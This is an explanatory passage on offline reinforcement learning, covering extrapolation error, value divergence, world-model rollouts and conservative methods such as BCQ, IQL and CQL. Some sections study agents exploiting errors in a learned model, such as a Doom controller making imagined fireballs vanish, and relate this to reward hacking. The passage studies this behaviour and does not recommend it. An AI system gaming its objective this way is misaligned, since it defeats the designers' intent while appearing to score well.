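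The errors can also come from gaps in the data, even when the data contain no noise. In another demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial to each of ten actions, using exact values at a few points and leaving out different points for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every training point, were less accurate between the points and led to more overestimation.

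In a fixed dataset, the largest errors in estimated action values tend to be on the actions with the least data, and taking the maximum favours those actions whenever the errors are positive. Overrating every action by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt and colleagues adapted to deep networks, uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to evaluate it, so an overestimate in the first set no longer inflates the action's value. This made value estimates for Atari games more accurate and improved game scores. But the correction depends on the two sets making different errors. If both overrate the bridge, its value stays too high. The passive Atari learners that Ostrovski and colleagues trained on another agent's data all used this correction and still generally failed.

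### Values that raise their own targets

In a table, the estimate for the bridge stays at its initial value. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* notes that a network instead extrapolates to missing actions from the values of observed ones. The network can therefore come to overrate the bridge even if its initial estimate was low.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, describe how such values can grow without limit. When training raises the estimate for a logged pair by 1, the shared parameters also raise the estimate for the next pair by some amount κ. The target depends on that second estimate, so it rises by γκ. The estimate catches up with its target if γκ is below 1, but if γκ is above 1, the target rises by more than the estimate does and the gap widens with every step. With κ = 1.05, the estimate settles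 when γ = 0.9, which gives γκ = 0.945, but diverges when γ = 0.99, which gives γκ of about 1.04.

The increase can exceed 1 outside the data. If a network's value estimates continue in a straight line beyond the last logged action, raising the estimate at that action tilts the line and raises the estimates further out by more. In the runs Yue and colleagues studied, the policy's preferred actions did move to the limits of the allowed range.

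For a whole log, a matrix takes the place of γκ − 1, and training diverges if its largest eigenvalue is positive. Yue and colleagues call this process self-excitation. In their experiments, a positive eigenvalue always coincided with divergence, and higher discount factors made divergence more likely. In one run, they fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a breakdown at step 605, which is when the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated copies of the network that practical methods use to compute targets, so its exact timings apply only to simplified training.

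Adding layer normalisation to the value network prevented divergence in their tests, even with 1% of the usual data. This fits the earlier result by Ziomek and colleagues that one such layer keeps predictions bounded, though they may still be wrong.

### Two agents, one dataset

Q-learning and related methods are off-policy, meaning they can in principle learn about one policy from data collected by another. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2019 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates action values and a second learns to pick actions with high estimated values. Each offline agent learned from one of three datasets.

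| Dataset | How it arose | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Another agent's million training steps, with large random changes to its actions for variety | Did worse than the agent that collected the data; its value estimates were highly unstable |
| Shared buffer | Another agent's million training steps, with both agents learning from the record as it grew | Did much worse than the acting agent in every trial; its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable |
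| Expert data | A million steps by a fully trained agent | Soon abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn; its value estimates diverged rapidly |

The shared buffer is the most informative case because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data at the same time. The amount and quality of the data therefore cannot explain why only one of them learned. The agents differed in their random initial networks and in which of them acted. As a result, the buffer contained data that corrected the acting agent's overestimates, but not the different overestimates that the offline agent made.

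These results are for value learning without safeguards against errors on unseen actions. *SMAC* (2026) reports that most offline methods now keep the policy near the data, exclude unseen actions from the targets, or lower those actions' estimated values. It still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem these methods try to overcome.

### Missing actions or bootstrapping

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) varied the training data to find the cause. They trained an ordinary learner on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learner's actual returns were negative, but its value estimates were very large and positive, and more expert data did not close the gap. The same kind of learner often did well on data from a random policy, which takes all actions with equal probability. Fujimoto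 and colleagues also found that DDPG learned two simple tasks from just 5,000 random steps.

Expert data are a poor basis for value learning without safeguards, because they never show the consequences of a mistake. Random data include many mistakes, but in harder tasks they seldom include the situations that matter. Kumar and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping from unseen actions is a key source of the failure. In a small grid world, they showed how bootstrapping spreads errors from poorly covered areas to well-covered ones.

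Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping by giving the passive learner the targets that the active one computed, so that both networks trained on the same data and targets. The passive learner no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They also took a trained agent and continued its training by regression on observed returns, without bootstrapping. Its play collapsed as badly as before. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

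Both studies attribute the failure to actions missing from the data, and their findings can be reconciled. Without bootstrapping, the values of logged actions may be accurate, but the network still has to extrapolate to the missing actions, and a policy that picks the highest-valued action may pick one of them. Bootstrapping adds a second problem during training, because it uses these extrapolated values to update the estimates for logged actions. Bootstrapping may also matter more for robots like HalfCheetah, whose policies can search a continuous range of actions for one with an overestimated value, than for Atari games, which have only a few possible actions.

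Two further results from Ostrovski and colleagues support this reading. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. Making the game's responses more random made no substantial difference, since this does not add new actions to the data. Training the passive network to copy the active network's outputs also removed much of the gap, presumably because those outputs include values for actions the active agent did not take.

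### Long horizons with plenty of data

Offline reinforcement learning can fail even when the dataset covers the right actions. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) created datasets with up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size, for four difficult simulated robot tasks. They removed goals that might need extrapolation and gave the learners exact positions instead of images. They also checked that the same algorithms could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects when trained on data from the same scripted behaviour.

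In tests of four standard methods, none solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest.

Park and colleagues attribute much of this to small errors in the targets, which accumulate as values pass backwards through many updates. They tested the idea on a simulated combination lock, where each correct action moves the agent one place forward and each wrong one sends it back to the start. With 512 places, information about the goal passes through roughly 500 updates to reach the start. Using 64 logged rewards in each target before bootstrapping reduces this to about eight. The 64-step version lost less performance as the lock grew longer, and similar changes helped on the robot tasks. Value errors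 explain only part of the failure, since one of the four failing methods only imitates the data and learns no values. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn.

*Transitive RL* (2025) points out that using more logged rewards shortens the chain of updates only by a constant factor and makes the targets noisier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that the logged rewards came from the behaviour policy's actions, so it is unclear which policy the learned values describe. AIQI had the same problem with the dispatcher's detour beyond the bridge.

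### Signs of trouble, and how to tell it from overfitting

A learner's own numbers can show some of these failures before anyone runs the policy.

| Sign | How to check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Values above the largest possible return | Divide the largest reward by 1 − γ. For the robot this is 8/0.1 = 80, so 90 is impossible | A value of 60 for the bridge is possible, but may be just as unfounded |
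| Values that rise while performance falls | Plot both during training, with performance measured in a simulator or limited trials | Performance is unknown if nobody can run the policy; steadily rising values are then the only part to watch |
| Results that depend on initialisation | Retrain from several random starting points and compare the chosen actions as well as the values | All the runs may share the same wrong assumption |
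| Actions at the limits of the allowed range | Compare the policy's preferred actions with the logged ones | The best action is sometimes at a limit |

Researchers have long observed the second sign. van Hasselt and colleagues saw Atari scores drop when overestimation began, and in *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) saw large dips in reward coincide with jumps in estimated value. Their agents learned online, so new experience could correct the estimates later.

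A policy can be poor even when its value estimates are stable. *For SALE* stabilises training by limiting targets to the range of values that the network gives to state-action pairs in the data, and layer normalisation has a similar effect. Both may remove the instability that would warn of a problem, while the ranking of actions remains wrong. In their Hopper tests, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup also trained policies to choose the actions on which an ensemble of value networks disagreed least. The values became stable, but the policies still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than batch-constrained learning.

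Extrapolation error is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples, because both can get worse with longer training. Ostrovski and colleagues found that extra updates on the same data lowered the passive learner's performance. The usual test for overfitting, checking the error on held-out examples, does not reveal extrapolation error, because a held-out trip by the long road contains no information about the bridge.

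A useful first step is to estimate the behaviour policy's values, using the next action in the log rather than the one with the highest estimated value. These estimates can then be compared with the actual returns on training and held-back trips. If they are accurate on the training trips but poor on the held-back ones, the network is overfitting. If they are accurate on both but the new policy's estimated values are much higher, either the new policy is better or the learner is overrating actions that are rare in the log. The next step is to count how often the new policy's preferred actions appear in the log.

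Training on a quarter, half and all of the log provides a second test. Overfitting should shrink as the data grow, whereas the gap in the HalfCheetah experiment remained. However, *A Tutorial* warns that more data also cannot remove the error from a network that is unable to represent its targets, and that this error can grow exponentially with the horizon. If more data of the same kind do not help and the preferred actions are rare or missing, extrapolation is the likely cause. If those actions are common, retraining with targets that use more logged rewards is a useful next test. An improvement would suggest that errors were accumulating over a long chain of updates.

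## Planning inside a learned model, and how it fails

Value learning goes wrong when its targets depend on actions missing from the logged data. With a world model, a policy can try those actions in the model and learn from the predicted outcomes, but those predictions are still extrapolations.

### Training on imagined steps

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that most offline model-based methods share.

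1. Train a world model, usually an ensemble, to predict the reward and the next situation for each logged step.
2. Pick a situation from the log, run the current policy in the model for k steps, and store the imagined steps.
3. Mix the imagined steps with logged ones and use the mixture to update the action values and the policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the third step is ordinary value learning except for the source of the training examples. Every trip from the depot in the delivery robot's log goes by road, but the policy also tries the bridge inside the model. If the model predicts a reward of 9 for a crossing, the estimated value of crossing rises. The thousands of training examples behind that estimate all come from one extrapolation.

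Other programs plan at the moment of decision, using a method called model predictive control. They simulate several short action sequences, carry out the first action of the best one, observe the result and plan again. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that a common version, which samples sequences at random, makes 9,216 model predictions for each real action. The paper's own version makes 15, because it starts from a trained policy's suggestions and improves them by following the gradient of the predicted reward. Replanning limits the damage from some errors, since each new plan starts from the real situation, but the first action may already have done harm that replanning cannot undo.

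### Why a search finds favourable errors

Suppose the robot's model correctly values the road at 50. The model also contains unfamiliar detours that are really worth 45 each, and its predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. With ten detours, the chance that at least one looks better than the road is about 6%. With a thousand, the chance is above 99%, so the robot almost always takes a detour and loses 5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but as in Q-learning, picking the highest estimate from a larger set increases overestimation.

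In a well-known demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018, not the 2026 overview of the same name) used a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the player's score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a world model on them to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. A small controller with 1,088 parameters learned to play entirely inside this model.

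In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could find the trick so easily. Its policy led to situations far from the training data, where the model was wrong, and the controller received the model's internal state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

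Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder to find by raising the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are. The table shows average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

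The controller that was almost perfect in the model at temperature 0.10 did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. Search does not explain the whole gap. With so little randomness, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so nearly every policy looked perfect and the controller could not learn to dodge. At 1.15, the model's game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the real task. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature because they could play the real game, which someone with only a log cannot do.

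A planner may choose a plan that depends on a model's error even when the error is obvious to a person. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which one imagined plan reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Someone asked which plan does the task better might well choose the shorter one, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

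### How one-step errors add up

Even without a search for errors, a model that is accurate over one step can be badly wrong over many. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next situations after any pair of situation and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, then for every policy

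|value in the model − real value| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) enters twice because a longer plan has more steps where an error can occur, and each error can affect more later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is much too loose for long horizons. Its usual proof lets the model misplace another share δ of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the imagined and the real distribution of situations, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. The bound becomes

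|value in the model − real value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For a worst one-step error of 1%, the two bounds compare as follows.

| γ | Largest possible total reward | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model predicts a 1% chance of permanent breakdown at each step. The false breakdowns act like extra discounting, so with γ = 0.99, the policy's value under the model is about 50, while its real value is 100.

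A planner's loss can be twice the bound on the model's error in valuing a single policy. The model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue another policy by the same amount. If the planner then chooses the second policy, its loss relative to the best policy can be the sum of the two errors.

The lemma also takes δ as given, and testing on held-out logs does not reveal it. A model can average 1% error on logged steps and still have a much larger error on a state-action pair missing from the log. Small errors early in a rollout can lead the model to such pairs, where its next prediction is worse.

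### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

A planner needs the right ranking of policies more than it needs the right values. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when a model gets the ranking wrong. In its definition, the real world and a learned model are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the real world, and J(π′) > J(π) in the model

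where J is a policy's expected discounted reward. The rewards are the same in both, and only the consequences of actions differ.

The paper's main theorem excludes trivial models, in which all policies have the same value, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all policies identically. Any other pair of models is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy obtained by slightly changing those probabilities. This condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and the set of policies that nearly always choose one particular action in each situation. Limiting a planner to good policies therefore does not remove the pairs of policies that the model ranks wrongly.

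In a small example, the delivery robot passes two forks on each trip. It takes a bridge at the first fork with probability p, and the bridge adds 3 to the trip's value. It takes a lane at the second with probability q. The lane leads to a bonus of 4 with probability 1/4 in reality but 1/2 in the model. On average, the forks therefore add 3p + q to the trip's real value and 3p + 2q to its value in the model.

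| Policy | Added value in reality | Added value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The second policy is better than the first in reality, but the model ranks it lower because its estimate of a policy's value has a different gradient from the real value. The gradient is the direction in which a value rises fastest as the probabilities change, and it is (3, 1) in reality and (3, 2) in the model. Since these directions differ, some policy changes must raise the real value and lower the model's estimate, such as raising p by 0.1 while lowering q by 0.2.

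The proof applies this reasoning to any world with finitely many situations and actions. Solving the Bellman equations gives a policy's value as a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so the value has a gradient everywhere. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at even one policy in the open subset, a small step from that policy produces a wrongly ranked pair. Otherwise, they point the same way throughout the subset. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, their gradient directions cannot match throughout one region and differ elsewhere, so they match for all policies. Any policy change that raises or preserves the value in one model then does the same in the other. The two models therefore rank all policies identically, which is the equivalent case that the theorem excludes.

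The definition copies one Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which the designer's true reward and a stand-in for it rank two policies oppositely. Skalse and colleagues also proved that such pairs are unavoidable on an open set of policies, but their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward, and that value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument covers both cases. The 2026 paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be turned into reward hacking, by constructing a reward that favours the situations and actions that the truly worse policy visits more often. The reverse is not always possible. For example, if rewards depend only on which button the agent presses, and every policy under comparison chooses buttons without regard to the situation, a wrong reward can change the ranking but a wrong prediction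 of what follows cannot.

The theorem does not show that the misranking is large, or that an optimiser will end up with the worse policy. In the example with two forks, the misranking is 0.1, and always taking the bridge and the lane is best in both reality and the model, so a planner that finds the model's best policy makes no mistake. In two of the paper's own examples, with three situations and a total reward of at most 10, the largest misrankings are 0.66 and 4.35. The paper lists as a limitation that its basic definition does not distinguish harmless misrankings from serious ones.

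The theorem also doesn't cover a choice between a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies has some stand-in reward that is informative and never misranks them. The 2026 paper shows that transition models have no matching guarantee. But in its counterexample, all possible models rank three policies identically, so exploitation is impossible. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a simulator to rank two timetables in the wrong order.

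### How long a plan can safely be

To separate small misrankings from large ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. It counts a pair of policies only if the real world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

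The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If both preferences exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. Both preferences therefore cannot exceed ε if the horizon is short enough to keep every error within ε. With a tolerance of 1, the most the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Worst one-step error δ | Longest safe effective horizon | Corresponding γ |
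|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

But δ is the worst error over all pairs of situation and action, including those without data. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will reach the far side of the untried bridge, but the bridge actually collapses and the robot lands in the river. The model then gives all of its probability to the wrong next situation, so δ is 1. Even if every prediction about the road is accurate to 0.0001, the safe horizon is 2 instead of 101. We cannot rule out a collapse from the logs, so we cannot use them to guarantee a longer horizon.

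Frauenknecht and colleagues use a bound that takes the model's worst error only over the region where the planner uses the model. If the planner never simulates crossing the bridge, the bound excludes the model's error there, but the guarantee then covers only plans that stay off the bridge.

Measuring δ is also difficult. The theorem assumes finitely many situations, and its measure of error ignores how far apart two situations are. If the robot's position is continuous and its movement has no randomness, a prediction off by a millimetre counts as fully wrong, just like one off by a kilometre. For such models, the formula is more useful for understanding how horizon and accuracy trade off than for calculating a value.

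### Wrong values at the end of a perfect rollout

Most researchers responded to compounding errors by keeping rollouts short. Sims and colleagues found that short rollouts cause a separate failure, which a better model does not fix.

Suppose a robot's log covers the first 10 metres of a corridor. The robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts start from logged positions and last five steps. The policy can reach the stretch between 14 and 15 metres only on the fifth step, when the rollout ends, so it never acts there. Those positions appear in the training examples as the next state, s′, but never as the state s whose value an update corrects. The targets for earlier positions still use whatever values the network gives them. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. More rollouts of the same length do not help, because no policy can reach these states before the last step.

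This is the same problem that missing actions cause in offline value learning, except that here it occurs at the end of the rollout. If the network overrates the last stretch of the corridor, the policy learns to head for it, and more rollouts then end there.

Sims and colleagues tested the effect by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones and changing nothing else. Earlier methods subtract a penalty for the model's uncertainty, and that penalty is zero when the model is perfect. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues developed, on simulated walking robots. RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

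| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

With a perfect model, the earlier method collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d, but its performance on HalfCheetah hardly changed, so the severity of the problem depends on the task. Sims and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty penalties had been working partly by accident. Uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where most edge-of-reach situations are, so a penalty meant for model errors also lowered the values there.

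Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small two-dimensional world with exact dynamics, 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. Performance improved at first, but the policy then began to aim for places with uncorrected values, and finally it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge. When they supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach situations, which made up 0.4% of those in training, the policy learned successfully.

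Imagined rewards help to distinguish this failure from model exploitation. In one Walker2d experiment, model errors alone could have explained the exploding values only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million per step. Its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. If values explode while imagined rewards stay realistic, the value estimates at the ends of rollouts are the more likely cause. Sims and colleagues caution that dynamics models can be very accurate on the standard benchmarks, and that the two problems may occur together elsewhere.

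### Short rollouts or long ones

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for short rollouts that start from recorded situations, instead of imagining whole episodes. One term in its error bound grows in proportion to both the number of imagined steps, k, and the model's error. Other terms, which reflect how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, shrink as k grows. If the model is accurate enough, the bound is therefore best at some k above zero.

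If rollouts are very short and nothing stands in for later rewards, the policy becomes short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, the policy maximises only the immediate reward. In practice, learners avoid this by adding a value estimate at the end of each rollout. The target for the first action is then

the k imagined rewards, each discounted + γᵏ × the estimated value of the final situation

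Ni and colleagues argue for long rollouts because the estimated value in the second term is the part most prone to overestimation, and the factor γᵏ shrinks its influence as k grows. However, longer rollouts also make more of the target depend on the model. The next table compares these effects for γ = 0.99, using Lobel and Parr's (1 − δ)ᵏ for the overlap between imagined and real situations.

| Imagined steps k | Weight of the final value estimate | Guaranteed overlap if δ = 0.01 | Guaranteed overlap if δ = 0.001 |
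|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 53% | 53% | 94% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 60% |

With a one-step error of 1%, the overlap falls as fast as the weight of the value estimate, so longer rollouts replace one unreliable part of the target with another. With an error of 0.1%, a 64-step rollout almost halves the weight of the value estimate and loses little accuracy.

The two sides consider different errors. The bound for short rollouts covers errors in the model but not errors in the learned value used at the end of each rollout, which Sims and Ni and their colleagues found to be the larger problem on their benchmarks. A fixed number of steps also limits both errors only crudely, because a model may be reliable for hundreds of steps on the road and for none on the bridge. Ni and colleagues therefore let rollouts run until the ensemble's predictions differ too much.

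### Agents that trained in a model and succeeded

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could dodge fireballs in the real game even though it had not played that game during its own training. Exploitation therefore did not prevent success, even in the case that made the problem famous. The strongest recent example of success comes from Minecraft, a video game about mining materials and crafting tools. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports agents that found diamonds after training with a world model, but they also played the real game for up to 100 million steps, and that experience could correct the model's errors.

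Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without letting it practise in the game. Using 2,541 hours of recorded human play, Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video and imitate the players, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour test games, each in a new world. No earlier agent had found any without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that used the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 to imitate the same recordings. Training in the model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains for harder items.

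Hafner and colleagues credit much of this to more accurate predictions of how objects interact. They asked a human player to attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model they tested. In that earlier model, a few placed blocks quickly turned into large structures the player had not built.

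Several design choices also leave less room for exploitation. Imagined sequences start from recorded play, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The model learns its dynamics from an even sample of all recordings, because training on successful sequences alone could make its predictions too optimistic. It is not told which task the agent is pursuing, so it cannot predict a diamond merely because the agent is looking for one. Each policy update depends on whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, not on by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also keeps a hugely overrated outcome from affecting the policy more than a slightly overrated one. Their comparison of agents shows that training in the model helped, but it does not separate the effects of these choices.

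Dreamer 4's success is mainly evidence that an agent can combine and improve behaviour that its data cover. The recordings include people completing the intermediate tasks, and the agent followed a fixed sequence of these tasks to get a diamond.

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model could apply what it learned about actions in one part of the game to others. They gave it recorded actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and video without actions for two other regions, the Nether and the End. Its predictions in those two regions reached 76% on one measure of image quality and 80% on another, where 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without any actions and 100% is that of one trained with all of them. The model had evidently applied what it learned about the controls to regions without recorded actions. It still needed video of those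 regions, because a model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions for scenes in the Nether.

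## Keeping the policy to what the data support

Researchers guard against extrapolation error and model exploitation in two ways. Some methods restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the logged data. Others allow every action but lower the estimated value of actions the data don't support, an approach called pessimism or conservatism.

### Choosing among familiar actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, is the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for extrapolation error. It changes one detail of ordinary Q-learning, which is that the maximum in the target covers only actions that someone took in the next situation:

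target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over those a′ for which the pair (s′, a′) is in the log

At the depot, that leaves only the road, so the road's value converges to 50 regardless of the bridge's initial value in the table. In a world without randomness, the rule is guaranteed to find the best policy that can be assembled from logged steps, provided that the log records an action in every non-terminal situation it reaches. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy and may be better, because the rule can join the start of one trip to the end of another.

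A robot with continuous steering almost never repeats an action exactly, so the neural-network version replaces the lookup with a model trained to imitate the logged actions. It chooses an action in situation s in three steps.

1. A generative model trained on the log proposes n actions, a₁ to aₙ, that the behaviour policy might have taken.
2. Another network shifts each proposal by an amount ξ, no larger than a limit Φ, to raise its estimated value.
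3. The agent takes the shifted action with the highest estimated value.

The action π(s) is the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) that maximises Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)). Setting n = 1 and Φ = 0 gives plain imitation, while a very large n and a Φ that spans all possible actions give Q-learning again, with the original problem. The designer chooses values between these extremes.

BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on all the datasets where ordinary value learning had failed, using the same settings throughout. When trained on data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, BCQ did much better than this noisy demonstrator. On clean expert data, simple imitation did best.

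A simpler method, TD3+BC, adds a single imitation term to an existing algorithm. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy π to maximise the average over the log of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the logged action and λ sets the weight of estimated value relative to imitation. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared term is at most 4, but Q can be any size, depending on the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q. For the robot, whose Q values are around 50, λ is 0.05. If the value network predicts a gain of 4 per unit of steering, the policy moves only 0.1 away from the logged action.

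On 15 datasets of simulated walking robots, TD3+BC scored 979 points in total, compared with 975 for the best earlier method and 595 for imitation. It trained in 39 minutes, while a more elaborate method took over four hours. But keeping the policy close to logged actions can favor an action that never appears in the data. Suppose half the logged trips pass a pillar on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The squared term is then smallest at 0, which steers the robot straight into the pillar unless the value term prevents it. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such averaging as a common failure of methods that restrict the policy.

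Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they tested, including their own, produced unstable policies. A policy that performed reasonably well on average could still do very badly in some episodes, and its performance depended on when training stopped. Policies trained online on the same tasks were much steadier. A good average is therefore not enough to justify deploying a particular offline policy.

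Both BCQ and TD3+BC still look up values for actions that the policy proposes, and some of those may be missing from the log. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids this during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, learn a separate value V(s) for each situation, using logged actions only, by minimising the average of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and w = 1 − τ otherwise

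With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action, because the loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates.

Suppose that at the fork beyond the bridge, the dispatcher took the detour, worth 2, on 90% of crossings and the direct lane, worth 8, on the other 10%. For a single trip, V at the fork is 2.6 with τ = 0.5, 5 with τ = 0.9 and 7.5 with τ = 0.99. The long road is worth 5, so the robot learns to cross the bridge only if its designer sets τ above 0.9.

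The method then trains the value of an action, Q(s, a), towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over random outcomes. Without this separate step, one lucky outcome would make an action look good. The policy then imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those with a higher Q(s, a) − V(s).

All methods that restrict actions can rule out good ones. If the bridge is sound, the robot gives up 3 in reward on every trip by avoiding it, and no setting of τ or λ can show whether the bridge is sound.

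### Making unsupported actions look worse

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the choice of actions open and changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the average over the log of

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · ( Q(s, a) − target )²

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and a is the logged action. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing the bracket lowers the values of whichever actions have high values and raises the value of the logged action. α sets the strength of this effect, and the last term is the usual error against the target.

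If the values are stored in a table, nothing stops the bridge's estimate from falling, because no logged step involves the bridge. As it falls, the bracket shrinks to zero and the road's value settles at its correct 50. The robot therefore stays on the road, even if the bridge is sound. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the policy's average estimated value is probably no higher than its true value. For simplicity, their proof assumes that the log contains every action in each logged situation, so it does not cover the bridge.

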